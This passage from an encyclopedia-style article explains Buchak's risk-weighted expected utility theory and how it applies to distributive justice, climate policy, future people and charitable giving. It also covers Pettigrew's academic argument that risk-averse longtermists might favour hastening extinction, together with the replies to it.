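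Suppose r(0.5) = 1/6, and a policy takes one unit of utility from each person in the worse-off half of a society. On Buchak's view, the policy is an improvement only if each person in the better-off half gains more than five units. Harsanyi would require a gain of more than one unit. Under Rawls's principle, no gain would be enough, because the worst off lose.

Buchak gives priority to people according to their rank, whereas Derek Parfit's prioritarianism gives it to people who are badly off in absolute terms. She does not hold that inequality is bad in itself. On her view, the verdict on a policy can depend on people whom the policy does not affect, as Nebel (2020) shows in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* with an example of four people. Two of them have 32 units each, and a policy would leave one with 16 and the other with 64. With weights that match r(p) = p², the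 policy lowers the value of the distribution from 32 to 27 if the other two people also have 32 each. If they have 80 each, it raises the value from 44 to 47, because the person who gains is no longer the best off and her gain counts for more. Similarly, an REU maximiser's preference between two acts can depend on states in which the acts have the same outcome.

A common objection to arguments from behind the veil of ignorance is that they ignore the difference between one life and many. A person may accept a loss in one state for a gain in another because both would be theirs, but one person's gain does not compensate another for a loss. Buchak replies that her view respects this difference, because it lets people take more risk than the default with their own prospects but does not let anyone impose the corresponding tradeoff on others.

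The derivation is no more secure than the Risk Principle. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, object that the principle gives more weight to the complaint that we took too much risk than to the complaint that we took too little. One could be more even-handed by averaging all the reasonable risk functions, or by ranking one option above another only if every reasonable risk function does.

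Buchak took up this asymmetry in her Jack Smart Lecture, *Taking Risks for Others*, at the Australian National University on 30 July 2026. She acknowledged that the principle as it stands lacks a justification, and that it is puzzling why we may deny someone the chance of a benefit but may not expose him to an equally large risk. Her solution is to connect choices made for one person with choices about distribution between people. In 2017 she had derived a view of distribution from the Risk Principle, but she now holds that the two support each other. At a conference earlier that month, she had presented the connection as a schema for taking risks for others, which can be filled in several ways and applies whether or not we know their attitudes (Buchak 2026).

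If we should give priority to the worse off, it is less surprising that we should also give priority to a stranger's worse-off "possible selves". This connection should appeal to people who already accept one of the two views. But mutual support does not by itself favour Buchak's pair of views over the utilitarian's, because a utilitarian can claim the same kind of support for counting everyone's interests equally and being neutral about risk on behalf of strangers.

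### Climate policy and the worst case

In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019), Buchak extends the Risk Principle to future people. We can't know their attitudes to risk, so we should attribute the default attitude to each. Any reasonable way of combining the attitudes of a large group should then give a very risk-avoidant result. She concludes that when a decision mainly affects a large group of future people, we should weight the worse consequences much more heavily than the better ones.

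This often leads to the same policies as the Precautionary Principle, which in its strict forms is concerned only with the worst case. But the reasoning and some of the recommendations differ. Suppose warming has a 90% chance of being mild and a 10% chance of being severe, and three policies have the utilities below. The REU column uses the same power function as the shoulder example.

| Policy | Mild warming | Severe warming | EU | REU | Worst case |
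|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 100 | 40 | 94.0 | 85.7 | 40 |
| Moderate cuts | 96 | 70 | 93.4 | 89.8 | 70 |
| Drastic cuts | 72 | 71 | 71.9 | 71.8 | 71 |

An expected utility maximiser takes no action. Someone who looks only at the worst case chooses drastic cuts, giving up 24 units in the likely case to gain one in the unlikely case. Under Buchak's default, moderate cuts are best.

In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023; abstract on PhilPeople), Buchak discusses the Precautionary Principle and Rawls's difference principle. She points out that one can base either principle on ambiguity aversion, arguing that we should decide pessimistically because we lack sharp probabilities. That defence weakens as climate science supplies better probabilities, but the argument from future people's risk attitudes does not, because it concerns how much weight to give bad outcomes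 once their probabilities are settled.

### The roped hikers

Richard Pettigrew thinks Buchak's default is too extreme for decisions about groups. In his example, as Kowalczyk and Venkatesh retell it, a lead hiker must decide whether to keep climbing in bad weather. Going on would give the group a great view from above the clouds but would also risk serious harm. She can't consult the hikers roped to her, though she knows a few of them would rather turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should descend.

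Under his amended principle, someone whose decision might harm members of a group should combine the risk attitudes of everyone affected, giving extra weight to the more risk-averse and less weight to attitudes that the evidence suggests few people have. One way is to take a weighted average of their risk functions. Suppose two of five hikers have r(0.5) = 1/6 and the other three are EU maximisers, with r(0.5) = 0.5. If the two cautious hikers count double, the group's r(0.5) is about 0.31. At even odds, the leader should go on only if the possible gain is more than about 2.2 times the possible loss. If all five had Buchak's default attitude, the gain would have to be more than five times the loss.

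Kowalczyk and Venkatesh share the intuition that the leader should descend, but they offer a simpler explanation, which is that people should not expose others to significant risks of harm without their consent. They suspect that averaging attitudes to risk has nothing to do with it. Their principle also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky operation that is beneficial on average if the patient has agreed to it, even if nobody knows the patient's general attitude to risk, and why you may give a friend a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash. Pettigrew avoids the wrong verdict about the raffle only by limiting his own principle to possible harms.

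The raffle seems an even harder case for Buchak, since the Risk Principle has no such limit. It implies that if a ticket is worth exactly its price on average and you don't know your friend's attitude to risk, you should give the cash. We can't use her shoulder example to decide between the two explanations either, because heat might cause the acquaintance pain he would not otherwise have had. A better test would be a choice between a sure benefit and a risky one, where neither could leave the person worse off than before. The intuition for caution is much weaker in that case.

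### When everyone prefers the other option

The Risk Principle covers choices for one person. When a choice affects several people, one can either combine their welfare in each outcome and apply a risk function to the totals, or calculate each person's REU and then combine those. Mogensen gives an example in which the two methods favor different options. Afryea and Beom-seok, who both have the risk function r(p) = p², can each have a welfare of 5, or a coin flip can decide which of them gets 11 and which gets 0. The flip guarantees a total of 11 instead of 10, so the first method favors it, however risk-avoidant the function applied to the totals is. But each person's REU is only 0.25 × 11 = 2.75 for the flip and 5 for the safe option, so both prefer the safe option. Adding their REUs also favors the safe option, by 10 to 5.5.

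Pettigrew's procedure, which starts from total welfare, favours the flip. A relative prioritarian can side with Afryea and Beom-seok, because she ranks an outcome in which one person has 11 and the other 0 below one in which both have 5. But she can't always avoid the conflict. In 2020 Simon Blessenohl proved that it arises for REU maximisers who have different attitudes to risk, and Nebel showed that it arises even if they all have the same attitude.

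The Allais choices give a simple example. Under one policy, Afryea gets $1 million for certain and Beom-seok has a 10% chance of $5 million. Under the other, Afryea has an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, while Beom-seok has an 11% chance of $1 million. If both make the usual Allais choices, both prefer the first policy. But we can arrange the draws so that, whichever ticket comes up, the two policies pay out the same pair of prizes and differ at most in who gets which. An impartial judge of outcomes would then be indifferent between them. If the second policy paid each person a dollar more, the judge would prefer it in every state, while Afryea and Beom-seok would still prefer the first.

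Nebel turns this into an objection to Buchak's use of the veil. Buchak's 2017 argument covers only distributions whose outcomes are certain. Nebel considers what Buchak's chooser would do if she knew neither who she was nor how a policy would turn out. In the table, Cat and Dan live under one of three policies, the two states are equally likely, and the weights come from r(p) = p².

| Policy | Cat and Dan in state 1 | Cat and Dan in state 2 | Value of each state's distribution | REU for Cat and Dan | REU behind the veil |
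|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 32, 32 | 56, 24 | 32, 32 | 38, 26 | 30 |
| E | 24, 32 | 56, 32 | 26, 38 | 32, 32 | 30 |
| F | 52, 24 | 24, 52 | 31, 31 | 31, 31 | 31 |

The chooser picks F, even though C brings a better distribution in either state and both Cat and Dan would prefer E. Choosing from behind the veil therefore neither guarantees the best distribution nor respects unanimous preferences. This is a serious problem for a view meant to guide climate policy, where outcomes are always uncertain. Buchak could use the veil only when outcomes are known for sure, but she would then need another rule for risky policies, and that rule would have to give up either respect for unanimous preferences or the guarantee of a better distribution.

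Pettigrew is willing to give up unanimity. He notes that even EU maximisers may unanimously prefer the policy with lower total welfare if they disagree about the probabilities. He also argues that we must justify to other people our choice of risk function, not the choice that results from it. Our probabilities and values may be held to other standards, such as the evidence and the correct theory of the good. In the 2024 version of *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen replies that this would be a strange kind of respect. Afryea and Beom-seok both want the first policy, and it would hardly satisfy them to hear that the second does equally well by their shared risk function. The two policies tie by that test whatever risk function Afryea and Beom-seok share, so the test isn't sensitive to their attitudes.

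Mogensen concludes that respecting people's attitudes to risk fits better with a morality based on what we can justify to each person than with consequentialism, the view that only the goodness of outcomes determines what we ought to do. Pettigrew uses his amended principle to argue that total utilitarians may have to favour human extinction, but if Mogensen is right, they have no reason to accept the principle in a form that respects what people want.

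Kowalczyk and Venkatesh instead doubt that a person's attitude to risk reveals what is in her interest. If it doesn't, the conflict between unanimity and better outcomes is less troubling, but we also have less reason to defer to her attitude, unless we are acting as her legal proxy or elected representative. Buchak's *The Value of Risky Prospects*, which PhilPeople lists as forthcoming in the *Journal of Philosophy*, compares several accounts of how the goodness of a risky prospect relates to the goodness of its possible outcomes. If a prospect's goodness for a person depends on her own risk function, we have an obvious reason to defer to it, but the conflict becomes harder to dismiss.

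### People who may never exist

Decisions about the distant future also affect who will exist. Someone who is never born arguably has no level of welfare, not even zero. If so, the risk-weighted expected utility of someone who exists in only some possible outcomes is undefined, and so is any sum that includes it. One could count only people who are certain to exist, but Mogensen points out that respect for risk attitudes would then have little bearing on the long-run future.

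Another option is to calculate each person's REU assuming a particular population exists, add these up, and then apply the risk function to the uncertainty about which population there will be. Mogensen tests this with an example from Tim L. Williamson, in which three states are equally likely and everyone has the risk function r(p) = p².

| Person | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
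| Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Beom-seok | never exists | 0 | 10 |
| Csaba | 0 | 0 | never exists |

Each state contains a different population, so the three totals are 4, 10 and 10, and the gamble is worth 4 + (2/3)² × 6 = 6.67. Now suppose that Csaba also exists in state 3, with a welfare of 1. States 2 and 3 then contain the same three people, and each person's welfare is uncertain even given that this population exists. Afryea and Beom-seok each have an even chance of 10 or 0, which is worth 2.5, and Csaba's prospect is worth 0.25. That population is now worth 5.25 instead of 10, and the value of the whole gamble falls to 4.56. Adding a life worth living has made the gamble worse, though nobody else's welfare has changed in any state.

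Some philosophers assign a welfare of zero to people who never exist, and on that view every possible person has a risk-weighted expected utility. Mogensen finds the view incredible but admits it would undermine his argument.

Our choices can also affect future people's attitudes to risk. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh describe someone who can have a child in her turbulent twenties or a different child in her stable thirties. The earlier child would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up risk-averse. The later child would certainly have a satisfactory life, and would grow up to love risk. If she has the earlier child, then given that child's aversion to risk, she should have waited, but if she waits, then given the later child's love of risk, she should have taken the gamble.

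The natural response of judging each option only by the attitudes of the people who would exist if she took it can favor an option that offers the same chances of worse lives. Suppose she will have a child with an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, worth 11 and 1 in the suburbs or 10 and 0 in the city. A child in the suburbs would grow up cautious, with r(p) = p², and one in the city would grow up bold, with r(p) = √p. The suburban prospect is then worth 3.5 and the city prospect 7.07, so by this rule she should move to the city.

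These cases count most against Pettigrew, because his principle requires an estimate of future people's attitudes to risk. Buchak can avoid the problem as long as those attitudes are unknown, since she then uses the same default for every option. But the Risk Principle also requires us to use a person's own attitude if we know it, so the problem returns once we can predict how our choices will affect future people's attitudes.

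## Should risk-averse donors try to prevent human extinction?

Buchak applied her theory to charity in her 2019 Derek Parfit Memorial Lecture at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. The published version, *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving?* (Buchak 2023), is about a donor who only wants to do the most good but can't be sure what her money will achieve. Buchak asks whether such a donor should spread her gifts, and whether she should prefer reliable aid to a small chance of affecting humanity's whole future.

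### Splitting a gift

Suppose you have $200 to give to two charities, and each $100 given to a charity does either 1 or 2 units of good, with equal probability. An EU maximiser values every division of the money at 3 units. A risk-avoidant donor with r(p) = p² values giving it all to one charity at 2.5. She values an even split at about 2.63 if the charities' results are independent, and at 3 if exactly one charity will do the larger amount of good, because the total is then certain. This could happen if two research programmes on Alzheimer's disease rest on rival theories of its cause. She may therefore split her gift even if one charity is slightly better on average.

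Ambiguity aversion can also favor splitting donations between charities. Suppose one charity has a 25% chance of success and another has a 75% chance, but you don't know which is which. Under the α-maximin rule with α = 0.25, giving everything to one is worth 2.75 and splitting is worth 3. Splitting has no such advantage if one charity's unknown probability doesn't limit what the other's could be.

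These results assume that nothing else in the world is uncertain. Buchak describes cases in which a risk-avoidant donor should give to only one charity. That charity may protect against an existing danger, such as a disease that may be spreading. Or other donors may already be giving heavily to the other charity, so giving to this one best hedges everybody's combined bet.

The most general exception comes from the philosopher Christian Tarsney. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. Every REU maximiser whose r rises throughout prefers the dominant option. Tarsney's work implies that if one option has a higher EU than another, some degree of uncertainty about the rest of the world will make the first dominant. The earlier choice between a sure 1 and an even chance of 0 or 3 shows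 how background uncertainty can matter even without dominance. With r(p) = p², the gamble on its own is worth only 0.75. If the value of everything else is independent of the gamble and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, taking the gamble adds about 1.48 to total REU, compared with 1 for the safe option. The gamble does better here because losing it no longer guarantees one of the worst outcomes, which now depend mostly on the value of everything else.

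James Snowden argued in 2019 that altruists should maximise expected welfare, and he rejects the risk-based reason for splitting donations between charities. He accepts other reasons to split, for example if one charity diagnoses a disease and another treats it. His argument will not persuade someone who already thinks we should be cautious on other people's behalf, so the disagreement still depends on whether something like the Risk Principle is right.

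### Insurance, steady aid and lottery tickets

Buchak then compares three kinds of programme. Steady aid, such as handing out mosquito nets, almost certainly does a small amount of good. Existential insurance, such as campaigning against nuclear weapons or taking precautions against pandemics, lowers the probability of a massively bad event. An existential lottery ticket raises the probability of a massively good event, such as settling Mars or extending human life indefinitely.

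In her model, the bad event has a utility of −100, the good event 100, and the neutral case 0. Insurance moves one percentage point of probability from the bad event to the neutral case, and the lottery ticket moves one point from the neutral case to the good event. Steady aid adds a little over 1 unit in the neutral case, so each programme adds 1 to EU. Buchak leaves the starting probabilities open, so the illustration here uses 0.05 for the bad event, 0.9 for the neutral case and 0.05 for the good event, with r(p) = p².

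The REU of doing nothing is then −100 + 0.9025 × 100 + 0.0025 × 100 = −9.5. Insurance raises the chance of avoiding the bad event from 0.95 to 0.96, so the weight on the first 100 units rises from 0.9025 to 0.9216, which adds 1.91 to the REU. The lottery ticket raises the chance of the good event from 0.05 to 0.06, but the weight on the second 100 units rises only from 0.0025 to 0.0036, which adds 0.11. Steady aid still adds 1.00.

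Donors usually don't know how much an existential programme changes the probabilities. Suppose insurance and the lottery ticket might each shift them by between zero and two percentage points, and α is again 0.25. The table shows the value each programme adds.

| Programme | EU | REU | Ambiguity aversion only | Risk-avoidance and ambiguity aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential insurance | 1.00 | 1.91 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
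| Steady aid | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Existential lottery ticket | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.06 |

A donor who is only risk-avoidant never ranks steady aid first, while one who is only ambiguity-averse does, and is indifferent between the other two options. A donor with both attitudes might or might not rank it first. In this example she narrowly prefers steady aid, but if the possible shift ranged only from 0.5 to 1.5 points, insurance would be worth 1.43 and she would choose it.

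The programmes have equal EU only by stipulation. When their EUs differ, risk-avoidance adds only modestly to the case for insurance against catastrophe, but it can destroy the case for a long shot. With r(p) = p², reducing the chance of an unlikely catastrophe can count for at most twice its EU, so steady aid that does more than twice as much good on average still ranks higher. The discount on long shots has no such limit. If the good event has a probability of one in a million, a slight increase in that probability counts for only about 1/500,000 of its EU. Uncertainty about the rest of the world may soften this discount. Tarsney tentatively concludes that we probably have enough of it that even people inclined to ignore tiny probabilities must favour work on existential risk whenever it has the highest EU, though he adds that other reasonable estimates would reverse this.

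Buchak reached a firmer conclusion in the lecture than in the paper. According to Pettigrew, she argued in the lecture that, if we must choose, morality requires us to avert extinction rather than improve the health of people alive now, but to improve their health rather than raise the chance of a wonderful distant future. This matches the REU column of the table, and she used the Risk Principle to justify relying on that column. In the paper, she leaves open whether donors should use their own attitudes, those of the people they want to help, or some objectively correct attitude. She thinks many of these answers lead to risk-avoidance, ambiguity aversion or both. She also leaves open whether each donor should take other people's gifts as given or consider what all donors achieve together. She notes that calling extinction far worse than the status quo assumes a particular way of adding up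 good across people, since the status quo already includes poverty and early death.

### Pettigrew's challenge

In Buchak's model, the catastrophe is the worst possible outcome. Pettigrew points out that survival could be worse than extinction, for example if a small oligarchy enslaved almost everyone for a billion years. Preventing extinction makes both a long happy future and a long miserable one more likely, and a risk-avoidant person gives the miserable one extra weight.

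In a January 2022 paper, Pettigrew compares doing nothing with giving to one of two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund tries to secure a long happy future, and the Quiet End Foundation works for a painless end to humanity. He counts a year of extraordinarily happy human life as one unit of utility, so ten billion people living that way for a billion years gives 10¹⁹ units. He revised the figures later that year in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew 2022), and the version published in *The Monist* in 2024 uses the revised figures.

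| Future | Utility, January 2022 | Probability, January 2022 | Utility, revised | Probability, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in a million | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middling | 10¹³ | about 99.9% | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁶ | 1 in 1,000 | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in a billion | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

In the January version, a donation to the Fund lowers the chance of extinction by six parts in ten billion, adding three to the chance of the happy future, two to the middling one and one to the miserable one. A donation to the Foundation raises the chance of extinction by six parts and takes two from each of the others. The Fund has the highest expected utility. Pettigrew then uses r(p) = p^1.5, which is less cautious than p² and values an even chance of 100 at about 35. The REU is 9.9785 trillion for the Fund,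 9.9800 trillion for doing nothing and 9.9830 trillion for the Foundation. Under REU, a moderately risk-avoidant donor should therefore give to the Foundation, which makes extinction more likely. Using his amended version of the Risk Principle, Pettigrew extends this conclusion to donors who are not risk-avoidant themselves.

This result depends heavily on the one-in-a-million chance of a long happy future. An approximate calculation, which Pettigrew does not give, shows how much. Let r(p) = pⁿ, and let p be the chance of the long happy future. A small increase in that chance is multiplied by npⁿ⁻¹, and a small increase in the chance of the miserable future by about n. The Fund adds three parts to the chance of the happy future and one to the chance of the miserable one. If we ignore the outcomes in between, where the stakes are much smaller, it therefore beats doing nothing only if 3pⁿ⁻¹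 > 1. Compared with the Foundation, the Fund makes the happy future five parts likelier and the miserable one three parts likelier, so it beats the Foundation only if pⁿ⁻¹ > 0.6.

If n is 1.5, the Fund beats doing nothing only if the chance of a long happy future exceeds 11%, and it beats the Foundation only if that chance exceeds 36%. If the chance is one in a million, the Foundation beats the Fund for any n above about 1.04. Someone with an n of 1.04 is almost neutral about risk, and values a 50% chance of 100 and otherwise nothing at 49.

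The January version also favours the Foundation by taking the same amount of probability from the happy and miserable futures, although the happy one starts out a thousand times as likely. A donation therefore removes a fifth of the chance of misery but only one part in 5,000 of the chance of happiness. The revised model corrects this. Each charity changes the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, and the other chances change in proportion. Pettigrew reports that the Foundation still wins for n above 1.5, and a similar approximation puts the threshold at about 1.41. The table shows how the threshold moves if the happy future becomes more likely but remains a hundred times as likely as the miserable one.

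| Chance of a long happy future | Hastening extinction wins if n is above |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.41 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.67 |
| 1 in 100 | 2.00 |
| 1 in 10 | 3.00 |

With Buchak's default risk attitude, where n is about 2.585, the Fund is the best choice if the chance of a long happy future is above about 5.5%. Many longtermists would put it higher. The chance of a miserable future matters just as much. If it were just under one in a hundred million instead of one in ten million, the Fund would be the best choice for any reasonable n, because the middling futures would be enough to justify survival.

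Pettigrew found that his result holds for n of at least 1.5 whatever the chance of extinction, including the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of one in six, and whether a donation has a large or a small effect. The conclusion depends mainly on the ratio between the two extreme futures and the tiny chance of the best one, which these tests do not address. Unlike an EU maximiser, a risk-avoidant longtermist has to defend the claim that there is a fairly high chance of a very good future.

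### Replies

Someone could resist the conclusion by arguing that human survival has value beyond pleasure and pain. A happy future might contain great art and science, which would add to its value without making the miserable future any worse. In the revised model, this addition reverses the result for n = 1.5 if it makes the happy future between two and three times as valuable. For n = 1.6, the happy future would have to be more than eight times as valuable. Someone could also hold that it is good for intelligent beings to exist whatever their lives are like, which would improve the miserable future too. Pettigrew thinks that intelligence matters because of what people can do with it, and in the miserable future they never do it. He gives a similar answer to the suggestion that people want humanity to continue, or that we owe it to past generations. Both present and past people wanted humanity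 to continue in a good state, so a miserable future would frustrate their wishes.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh accept risk aversion for the sake of argument but doubt that hastening extinction is a good way to act on it. Donors could instead work to prevent what might make a long future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism or factory farming. For the same reduction in the chance of misery, making good or middling futures more likely is better than making extinction more likely, whatever the donor's attitude to risk.

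Pettigrew's numbers make this reply look very strong. In the revised model, the Foundation raises the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, but this lowers the chance of the miserable future by only about one in a trillion. A programme that moved one trillionth of probability from the miserable future to the middling one would be better in every respect. Pettigrew also considers a case where both charities spend some of their money on improving the future if there is one. The Fund then soon overtakes the Foundation for n = 1.5, though the Foundation keeps its lead much longer for n = 2. But this compares two mixed programmes, and a donor could pay for the improvements without trying to change the chance of extinction.

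Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also argue that efforts to hasten extinction would probably make misery more likely. Voluntary extinction would require practically everyone to stop having children. More realistic methods, such as building weapons for a future war or burning fossil fuels as fast as possible, could leave survivors in a much worse world. The Foundation reduces the chance of misery so little that an added chance of one in a trillion would more than cancel out the reduction. So the argument gives a risk-avoidant donor no practical reason to seek extinction, but it does give her one to ask what kind of future she is helping to preserve.

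Kowalczyk and Venkatesh find that REU can count against keeping humanity's options open. Imagine that a civilisation on each of two planets will become a utopia, worth 100, or a dystopia, worth −100. There is a 70% chance that both become utopias and a 30% chance that both become dystopias. With r(p) = p², each planet's prospect is worth −2, so extinction, worth 0, is better. People on one planet can end their civilisation now, or wait to see whether they can reach the other planet and prevent a civilisation there too, which has a 50% chance of being possible. The total is worth −2 if they act now and −15.5 if they wait. Waiting halves the chance of a utopia on the other planet from 70% to 35%, which cuts its weight from 0.49 to 0.1225, but halving the chance of a dystopia cuts its weight only from 0.51 to 0.2775. Under REU, they should therefore act at once, even though waiting might let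 them prevent a gamble they consider unacceptable. The same feature of REU can make a person avoid free evidence, and it weakens the common argument that extinction should be delayed because later generations will know more and be able to do more.

### Use by effective altruists

Buchak's theory has also influenced how some effective altruists compare causes. Laura Duffy (now Laura Muresianu) wrote Rethink Priorities' October 2023 report *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, which compares work on existential risk, global health and animal welfare. The report uses REU to represent a wish to avoid the worst states of the world. In its model, these are combinations of great suffering among hens, great suffering among shrimp and the loss of humanity's future.

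If the benefits of work on existential risk last for 10,000 to 100,000 years, that work is at least five times as cost-effective as the next-best option, both in expected value and in REU without ambiguity aversion. If they last for only 100 to 1,000 years, it is about as cost-effective as campaigns to free hens from cages. Strong ambiguity aversion makes the riskier existential projects worse than doing nothing, but projects that are unlikely to backfire remain cost-effective. These findings fit Buchak's three-programme model. They do not answer Pettigrew's argument, because the report's list of bad states does not include a long future that is worse than extinction.

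Rethink Priorities also considers donors who are averse to making no difference. Such a donor applies the risk function to the good she does rather than to the state of the whole world. This reverses Buchak's ranking of insurance and steady aid. In the three-programme example with r(p) = p², a 1% chance that insurance makes a difference of 100 is worth only 0.01, while steady aid is worth 0.90. According to its report, a donor who would give up a certainty of saving ten people only for at least a 3% chance of saving 1,000 should not fund any of the existential projects it examined. Many people who call themselves risk-averse about charity may mean this. Buchak's theory supports this attitude only if a donor should care about her own contribution instead of how well the world goes. Rethink Priorities has since said that it plans to use REU and other theories alongside expected value, partly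 to find options that do well under all of them.

The dispute about extinction also bears on AI. Pettigrew suggests that AI safety research could increase the risk of a miserable future, because imagining the worst uses of a technology may show bad actors how to carry them out. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh warn that anyone who sped up AI in the hope of ending humanity might instead leave people alive but powerless. One commenter in an online discussion of Pettigrew's argument noted that AI strategy depends on how bad human extinction is compared with the other futures AI might cause. If some of those futures are worse than extinction, a risk-avoidant donor has reason to give extra weight to preventing them, even if human extinction from AI is much more likely.
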